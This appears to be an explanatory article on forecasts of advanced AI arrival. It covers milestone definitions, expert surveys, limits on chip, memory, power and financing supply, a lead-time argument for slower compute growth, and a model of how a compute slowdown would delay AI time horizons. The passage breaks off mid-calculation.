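# How deployment frictions and compute constraints affect forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

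## What do AI forecasts predict, and where can delay enter?

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world, and they call these estimates "timelines". A timeline is a probability distribution over many years. People usually quote its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Forecasters produce timelines by polling experts, extending trends in computing power and test scores, or simulating AI research and the resources it uses.

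All of these methods involve assumptions about speed. Funding, chip supply and the number of researchers have grown very fast, but growth in any of them could slow. Hospitals, law firms and factories then have to adopt the finished AI systems, which may take longer than building them did. A chip shortage delays the building of AI systems, while a hospital's reluctance to adopt them delays their use.

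### The events behind the dates

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is the most familiar milestone but probably the least useful, because people define it in incompatible ways. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it by ability, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists that definition alongside others based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits. A company could plausibly build systems that meet the charter's definition well before it made that much profit.

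Other milestones are easier to classify. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, so it has an *effects date*, the date at which an ability has changed the economy or society to a stated degree. Full automation of remote work means AI that can do any job a person could do entirely through a computer, even if no employer uses it for one. This milestone has a *capability date*, the date at which a system able to do the work first exists. Deployment friction is anything commercial, legal, organisational or physical that delays the use of an existing capability, so it widens the gap between the two dates.

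The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of increasingly advanced capability milestones tied to AI research. The first is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with a SAR would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and the group considers it sufficient to automate all white-collar work.

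SAR is probably easier to reach than TED-AI. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* points out that TED-AI would imply automated AI research (cost aside), but would also require fixing every remaining weakness relative to people, including in vision. The essay also notes a problem with the definition of TED-AI. Engineers deep in the chip supply chain have detailed experience that an AI would not have by default, so a very capable system could fail to qualify because it is unfamiliar with their work.

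The definition of AGI can shift a forecast date considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction. For the spring 2026 round, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined AGI as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A model that a company kept to itself would not count, so what looks like a forecast of capability also includes a little deployment friction.

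The median expert gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, but both figures assume that it arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Without the assumption, the chance of arrival reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which happens in roughly the later 2050s. This date is approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

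Forecasts can use the same label for different events. The AI Futures Project runs a public forecasting contest, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI better than humans at every cognitive task. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, used the same phrase in a survey of researchers for machines that beat humans at every task, including physical ones, and got 2047. If robots couldn't wire a house, that would delay the second event but not the first. The respondents also differed, so wording doesn't explain the whole 17-year gap.

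Forecasts also differ in whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the group had previously been unclear about this, since its supplementary material implied one assumption while some of its forecasters made the other. The group's current forecast that SAR will likely arrive in 2027 therefore doesn't account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. Someone who agreed with every technical judgement behind it but expected a pause would give a later date.

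### A 69-year gap in one survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. As a group, they gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047, but did not give the same chance of all occupations being automatable until 2116, 69 years later.

The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour are both capability dates, so the 69 years between them are not the researchers' estimate of how long adoption takes. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when every occupation has reached the point where "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions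 included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless reads the gap much as an adoption estimate, describing full automation as a milestone that requires economic deployment as well as capability.

Read literally, the two events are nearly the same. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* notes that Katja Grace, who leads the survey, meant "task" very broadly, so that a whole occupation counts as one complicated task. A machine that does every task should then be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what accounts for the gap, but offer some possible explanations. Only the first question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who got the second question had already worked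 through four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and named one that they expected to be among the last automated, which may well have focused their attention on the hardest cases.

Independent evidence shows that these answers depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, which put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away. The other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities, which put it 17 years away. The gap between the task and occupation answers was more than sixty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it isn't noise from a single round. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations, but the survey assigned them at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. AI Impacts'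 *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions and suggests quoting a range, from a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. That range seems a fairer summary than either median.

The 2023 answers are now out of date, since they came a year before OpenAI's o1, the model that began the current wave of training AI to reason at length. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions another round in 2024, whose results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. The review quoted above, from April 2026, still treats the 2023 round as the latest large one.

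A newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), deliberately separates AI's capability from its economic effects. It described three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030, told respondents that these descriptions did not concern adoption, and asked them to forecast the economy under each. On average, economists assigned a 61.4% probability to the moderate or rapid scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching the cost and reliability of human work today. Even then, economists forecast annual GDP growth of only 3.5%, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62% to 55% by 2050.

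The economists also forecast growth without assuming any scenario, and most of those forecasts stay close to historical trends. Their reasons included slow adoption, but also unfavorable demographics, policy responses and historical base rates. If they had similar reasons for their rapid-scenario forecasts, friction explains only part of the gap between what AI can do and its effect on growth. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from differing beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from differing beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

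*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a different kind of disagreement between staff at the AI company Anthropic and the public. More than half of the staff think that by 2030 AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. But the link between expecting this and expecting higher unemployment looks very similar in the two groups. An argument about "timelines" could therefore be about AI's capability, the main disagreement between insiders and outsiders, or about its effects, the main disagreement among experts.

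### From money to economic effect

The chain of steps that most quantitative forecasts assume helps show where a delay acts. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, follows this chain with three modules. One covers AI development, one maps computing power to automation, and one turns automation into economic output.

The chain starts with money, which buys chips and the data centres that house them. These provide compute, the computing power used for AI, which people measure in operations (FLOP), chips or dollars. An AI company divides its compute between making models (training compute), testing research ideas (experiment compute) and running finished models (inference compute). These uses compete for the same chips, and their purposes overlap. Inference compute can raise a model's ability as well as serve customers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by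 2030?*, OpenAI got steadily better accuracy on coding problems by letting o1 think for up to 100 times longer than normal.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in method that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Forecasters combine it with training compute into one quantity:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{gain from algorithmic progress}$$

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimates that training compute grows about 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x, so effective compute grows about 12x a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* derives training compute from investment and from how much computation a dollar buys.

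The concept is less precise than the equation suggests. Claiming that a new method is equivalent to tripling compute requires a measure of capability, because the claim compares the amounts of compute needed to reach the same capability with and without the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes this point and adds that a single number for training compute is becoming a worse measure of ability.

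Time horizon is the most widely used measure of ability in these forecasts. It is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80% success on software tasks. Any model's horizon is longer at 50% success. 80,000 Hours reports that horizons for coding and similar work doubled every seven months before 2024 and now double every four months. A forecaster can extend that trend to whatever horizon seems to match the milestone, though Lifland and colleagues doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats compute as a main driver of the trend, so limits on chip production, investment or energy would slow it.

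After developers build a capable model, they release it, firms begin to use it, and finally it affects the economy. Each step can be slow for different reasons.

| Link in the chain | What can hold it up | Date it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Money to chips and data centres | Cautious investors, limits on chip production and electricity, long lead times | Both |
| Chips to a capable model | Too little experiment compute, time to retrain models with new methods, a deliberate pause | Both |
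| Capable model to general release | Safety testing, restricted access, too little inference compute | Effects date |
| Release to use by firms | Regulation, social norms, the work of fitting AI into existing systems | Effects date, and the capability date if lost revenue cuts investment |
| Use to economic effect | Steps that AI cannot do and that hold up the rest of the work | Effects date |

A delay in AI capability need not delay its economic effects by the same amount. If firms start reorganising only once a capable system exists, a two-year delay in capability also delays the effects by two years. But if they use those two years to rewrite rules and retrain staff, the effects may be delayed by much less.

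The fourth row is contentious because it lets friction at the end of the chain cause delay at the start. AI revenue pays for a growing part of the next round of chips. 80,000 Hours puts annualised revenue from frontier models at over $100 billion, and the projected cost of a training run at the scale it expects to be possible by 2028 at about $10 billion. On those figures, adoption could fall well short of expectations and revenue would still cover the training run, though revenue has to pay for other things too.

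### A lost year and a lower growth rate

Delays also differ in shape. Some are one-off: a dispute holds up chip deliveries for a year, and then growth resumes at its old rate. The whole curve shifts to the right, and every later milestone arrives a year late. Others lower the growth rate itself, and then the cost depends on how far away the milestone is. If a milestone needs $R$ times today's effective compute, and effective compute multiplies by $g$ each year, the wait is

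$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

If growth in training compute slowed from 4x to 2x a year while algorithmic progress stayed at 3x, effective compute would grow 6x a year instead of the 12x given above.

| Effective compute still needed | 12x a year | One lost year, then 12x | 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 0.9 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.8 years | 3.8 years | 3.9 years |
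| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 years | 6.6 years | 7.7 years |

The lost year costs a year in every row. Slower growth costs about four months for the nearest milestone, about thirteen for the middle one and about twenty-six for the farthest. (The example is probably too kind to slower growth, because research ideas need compute for testing, and algorithmic progress would likely slow as well.)

Two people can therefore agree about the future supply of chips and still disagree about how much a shortage would delay SAR. Halving the multiple by which effective compute grows each year would cause only a short delay if SAR needs ten times today's effective compute, but a delay of more than two years if it needs a million times as much. The effect also depends on when the slowdown starts. 80,000 Hours expects investment and the research workforce to run into limits around 2030, and that slowdown would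 not delay a milestone that effective compute reaches before then.

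## What limits the growth of computing power for AI?

Computing power grows only as fast as its scarcest input allows. Makers of AI chips need a leading-edge chip factory (a "fab"), specialised memory and a packaging line that joins the memory to the processor. Data centre operators need a building, electricity and permits, and have to pay for them well before any revenue arrives. Governments also restrict who may buy the chips. Some of these limits ease within a year, while others take five years.

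### From spare capacity to shortage

The AI boom began with a lot of slack in the supply chain. Steve Newman points out in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips (GPUs) a year, mostly for video games. Fabs can switch to new designs easily, so Nvidia and its competitors could take over existing production instead of waiting for new factories. (Newman calls this slack an "overhang". It is a different thing from the overhang that might build up during a pause in training.)

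By May 2026, Newman thought demand for compute was outpacing supply, mainly because of AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request. A software engineer running several agents can easily use more compute in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. Rents for four-year-old H100s, the Nvidia chips that powered the early boom, had been falling but began to rise. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the year's rise in hourly GPU prices at about 30%.

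In late 2025 people were talking about an AI bubble. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that by April the leading AI companies worried they had bought too little computing power. Some had underestimated demand, and others had failed to secure electricity, chips or data-centre leases in time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes Anthropic's paying customers running into usage limits and outages. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they'll have, and buying too much hurts their margins. Usage limits at one company could reflect bad planning, so the rents on old chips are better evidence of a general shortage.

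### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the computation, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. Advanced packaging connects the two through a thin layer of silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic and also does the packaging, using a process called CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

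In 2025, packaging and HBM were scarcer than advanced logic. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A designer that needed more logic could outbid other buyers, such as phone makers, but there were almost no other buyers of packaging and HBM, so making more AI chips required new production lines.

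Packaging was the first bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the worst shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, from roughly 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports an industry rumour of at least 200,000 a month in 2027. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so TSMC can add capacity within about a year of ordering. But demand has kept up with each expansion. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

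Memory has been the tighter limit since 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain a bottleneck through 2027. All three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines used in them, which suggests that buyers can't get HBM quickly just by spending more. Newer chips also need more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase. The shortage has spread to ordinary memory. Newman cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory manufacturing capacity in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027, and notes that laptops and phones are already getting more expensive.

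Advanced logic is probably the next bottleneck, and it is the slowest to relieve. AI's 12% share can double only three times, to 96%. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where it competes with other large buyers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that supply there was already short in the third quarter of 2026, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of TSMC's advanced capacity. Once AI designers can no longer take wafers from other industries, growth depends on better chips and new fabs. A new fab takes four to five years, so one that TSMC decided on in late 2026 would start adding capacity around 2031.

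### Buildings, power and permits

Construction has delayed the largest AI sites less than one might expect. They now go from empty land to operation in under two years. In August 2024 the biggest data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, and by June 2025 the record was about 300,000. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months since xAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in 2024. The record for electrical capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It has grown more slowly because newer chips do more computation per watt.

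These are records, however, so they describe the companies best able to get a site built. Power supply is harder to speed up than data-centre construction, and large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. A developer that already has a grid connection, permits and equipment on order therefore has an advantage that a richer competitor with only undeveloped land lacks. Anthropic, for example, is getting 1.43 gigawatts of data-centre capacity from five projects with different sponsors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that this lets the company assemble powered sites in parallel instead of waiting for one developer to prepare them all.

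Permits can take even longer. US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though developers can start them before raising the money, and the current political climate probably shortens them. So far, power and permits seem to have affected who can build and where more than how much gets built in total. OpenAI's data-centre power grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that, which would have been hard if a shortage of electricity were holding back the whole industry. The same growth rate gets harder to sustain as the total rises, and AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State.

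### Export controls

US export controls affect who gets compute more than how much of it there is. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers. New US rules then effectively closed that market, which eased the HBM shortage in the US. By the second half of 2025, the four US designers were consuming nearly all the HBM supply.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2. US export controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which limits how many advanced chips Chinese fabs can make and so probably lowers world supply somewhat. The US government could lift the controls in a day, but if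 it doesn't, Newman expects China's chip industry to need many years to catch up.

This limit matters little for forecasts of when a capability first exists anywhere, as long as US companies are ahead, but it matters more for forecasts about China. Newman puts Chinese models about eight months behind and argues that China also lacks the data centres to use AI as intensively as the United States does, which would delay AI's effects there as well as the capability itself.

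### Who pays before the returns arrive

The Information cites the cost of data centres in support of the view that capital, not compute, is becoming the main bottleneck. It quotes an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. It also cites a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would take nearly $7 trillion of investment.

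Anthropic's financing suggests that the limit was not binding in 2026. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since traced nearly that much debt to the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy over a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for the five data-centre projects.

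Lenders took this risk partly because suppliers shared it. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. The largest block of guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. Some investors lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, but they receive 8.5%, partly because they are also last in line for repayment.

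This is one company, though, and its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Broadcom and Google, which provide the guarantees, also profit from the AI boom, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt them just when borrowers needed their support. Meanwhile, Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at the big cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, these companies would have to borrow or increase their income faster to keep raising their spending.

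### The lead-time argument

In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI combined these physical and financial limits into a two-part argument that compute growth would soon slow.

First, investors won't commit everything at once. Expanding computing power a thousandfold costs at least a thousand times as much, and the returns are very uncertain, so investors prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, implies that it would be best to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Edelman and Ho call this result dubious.

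Second, lead time, which is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and using it, grows with each expansion. A company that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days, but one that needs tens of millions may have to wait for a new chip factory to be built.

| Main constraint | A company's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
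| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion. That range spans four tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

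Edelman and Ho apply the rule to OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion worth of compute. Its spending on compute had risen from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, a factor of about 2.2. A trillion dollars' worth is 67 times as much as $15 billion, and at 2.2x a year the company would need

$$n = \frac{\ln 67}{\ln 2.2} \approx 5.3 \text{ years}$$

to get there, or until about 2030. Multiplying by 2.2 covers 0.34 of a tenfold step, so each such multiplication adds 0.34 years to the lead time. These additions accumulate, because each round of investment waits for results from the last. The first 2.2x takes a little over a year and the final one takes almost three. Summing over the whole expansion gives approximately

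$$T \approx n + \frac{0.34\,n^2}{2} \approx 5.3 + 4.8 \approx 10 \text{ years}$$

which moves the trillion-dollar cluster to about 2035, the date that Edelman and Ho give.

Most of the five-year delay comes from assuming that investors wait for one round to show a return before paying for the next, so someone could accept every lead time in the table and still reject most of the delay. If investors paid for later rounds without waiting, lead times would delay the trillion-dollar cluster only once, by about a year for each of the 1.8 tenfold steps, and it would arrive around 2032.

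Edelman and Ho acknowledge that computing power could grow faster or slower than they expect. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years would be more typical. Developers build very large data centres in phases, with work on several buildings overlapping, and can apply for permits before they have funding. With enough political will, a government could pay for an "AI Manhattan Project". Investors might also learn to predict returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for deployment, and AI or robots might eventually speed up construction. However, Edelman and Ho may have missed some bottlenecks, such as a shortage of trained workers.

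Edelman and Ho also say that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", although the rest of their argument uses a year. The same formula gives a delay of about 1.6 years for four months, about 3.2 years for eight months, and nearly five years for a full year. They still expect that nobody can shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown.

### The argument against the record of 2026

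The predicted slowdown has not begun at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025, whereas the lead-time argument implied growth slightly below 2.2x. Anthropic was probably growing even faster.

A single company can increase its computing power faster than the industry does by renting capacity that already exists. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could still take over plenty of capacity used by others. But if they start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only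 about as fast as the industry does.

Worldwide growth in AI compute is therefore a better test of the physical limits. It has slowed since 2023, but hardly at all since 2024. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the amount of new AI compute added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Some signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July.

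Growth in the installed stock appears to be falling more steadily. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. It roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's newest annual figure, from November 2026, is 2.6x. This decline is about what one would expect from the slowdown that had already happened by 2024, so it is weaker evidence of a further slowdown than it seems. If additions grow 2.5x each year, the stock eventually grows at that rate too, but after a surge like the one in 2023, its growth falls to 2.5x only gradually.

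Operations per second are also an incomplete measure of what the hardware can do. The same November analysis found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, because that work depends heavily on memory and communication between chips, both of which have improved. Forecasts of how many agents companies can run should probably use this faster growth rate, while forecasts of training should stay closer to the slower growth in operations per second.

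The 2026 shortage partly fits the lead-time argument. Companies that had been cautious in 2025 could not simply buy more computing power a few months later, because chips, power and leases take time to arrive. But investors' response fits the argument poorly. Anthropic's lenders committed most of their money before the company's revenue jumped, and they release the TPU funds as racks arrive, in about 16 stages, without waiting to see what each stage earns. Broadcom and its financial partners hope to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts for several AI companies through 2028, which would cost about a trillion dollars at Huang's upper estimate. No contract commits them to this expansion, but the plan is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors pause after every step.

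### A slowdown between 2028 and 2032

A slowdown in that period still looks likely, but the size of the economy and the supply of advanced logic chips now seem better reasons to expect one than investor caution. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, and the big cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. Four more years of 70% growth would bring the total to roughly $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's gross world product. Epoch AI argues that growth on the scale the top AI companies are used to could continue only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

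Fab construction schedules suggest a limit at around the same time. Newman reports the conventional view that AI will be using most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, after which the current growth rate can't continue. Only fabs that companies are already building or will approve very soon could add the capacity to prevent this. Both constraints fit the limits that 80,000 Hours expects around 2030, though none of these dates is precise to within a year or two.

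Computing power for AI would keep growing even if spending growth slowed. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 70% more spending buys about 2.2 times as much new compute as the year before. If spending growth fell to 20%, each year's new compute would still be about 1.6 times the previous year's. Even with flat spending, the total stock of compute would keep growing for years.

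Growth in training compute may also slow later than growth in total compute, because an AI company can move chips from other uses into training. In 2025 Edelman and Ho thought this could sustain 5x annual growth in training compute for another one to two years. By late 2026 that period is ending, and companies that want to maintain this growth will have to take chips from experiments and customers or get a larger share of the world's supply.

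## How much later does advanced AI arrive if computing power grows more slowly?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that a slowdown in compute, such as from a chip shortage around 2030, would hold back AI progress both directly and by slowing the search for new ideas, which matter a great deal but also take compute to find. They conclude that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon of the best AI systems also grows half as fast. If compute follows OpenAI's spending plans, some milestones would arrive years later.

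### Why time horizon might grow in proportion to compute

The model covers the compute that an AI company uses for research and development, and leaves out what it uses to serve customers. Training compute is $C$ and experiment compute is $E$. The first equation is

$$Y = F(AC)$$

where $Y$ is the time horizon at 50% success and $A$ is the gain from algorithmic progress, so $AC$ is effective compute. $F$ is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. At this stage its shape can be anything smooth.

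The second equation, which comes from the economics of innovation, describes how fast algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help. If it is 1, twice the experiment compute doubles the speed of improvement, and if it is lower, the benefit is smaller. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the proportional growth rate of algorithms:

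$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

More experiments raise this growth rate, and past successes lower it, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If algorithms improve too slowly to keep up with experiments, the fraction rises and progress speeds up. If they improve too fast, the fraction falls. Growth therefore settles at the point where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Writing $g$ for a growth rate, that point is

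$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent speeds this settling takes months. In the model, the pace of algorithmic progress therefore depends on how fast experiment compute grows. If experiment compute stopped growing, researchers would still find improvements, but the rate of algorithmic progress would fall towards zero.

The third step connects both kinds of compute to time horizon. Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

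$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

If the company divides its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate $g$, and the equations combine into

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

This makes horizon growth proportional to compute growth, provided that $\gamma$ stays the same as models improve. The argument that it does is based on past growth rates. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate, according to estimates based on tax filings, Epoch AI's data and guesses about chips and prices. Two constant growth rates imply a constant $\gamma$. $F$ is then a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor.

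(These growth rates are logarithmic. Halving growth of 4x a year gives 2x a year, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ from earlier work on OpenAI. With those values, ten times the research compute lengthens the time horizon nearly eightfold. About half of that growth comes through better algorithms, which are themselves a result of the added compute.

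The most contestable feature of the second equation is that it leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues defend this as a simplification, and as plausible if compute is the main bottleneck. The omission rules out a software-only singularity by assumption, because no amount of AI labour can speed up research without more chips. An appendix adds human researchers, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so leaving out human researchers makes little difference, though leaving out AI researchers might make more.

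### A test on two families of models

If $F$ is a power law, the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models made with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes made with nearly the same methods, so the differences within a family come mostly from training compute. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

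They fitted one slope to the resulting 30 data points, letting each combination of family and benchmark start from its own level. The single slope accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906) over roughly four orders of magnitude of training compute. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top, which would count against a power law. But Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had relatively little data for its size and probably wasted some compute. Replacing each model's actual compute with the minimum needed to predict text equally well raised the R² to 0.949.

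That is a good fit, but the test supports the argument less than it seems to. It covers only two model families, Llama and Qwen, which were already behind the frontier, and it bears only on the first equation. It can't show whether *algorithms* improve faster when companies run more experiments. The paper's evidence for that claim is that horizon and compute both grew exponentially. But OpenAI's staff also grew exponentially, so the same trends would appear if researchers were responsible for most of the progress and compute merely grew alongside them.

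### A month of work in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

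On the old trend, AI would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2029. If computing power grows more slowly, it would reach that rate in 2033. With the slowdown, an 80% success rate would come seven years later than the old trend suggests.

Harder milestones slip further because AI covers more of the distance to them after the slowdown has begun. Suppose that from a date $t_s$ each doubling takes $k$ times as long as before. A milestone that the old trend would reach at a later date $T$ then slips by

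$$\text{delay} = (k-1)(T - t_s)$$

If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 slips by one year and one due in 2031 slips by three. Higher reliability has the same effect as a longer task, since the 80% horizon reaches any given length later. (A four-year delay to a milestone due in 2029 implies that OpenAI's projection cuts the growth rate by more than half.)

The effect is largest when the slowdown starts immediately. Going from a 16-hour horizon to 167 hours, a working month, takes

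$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings}$$

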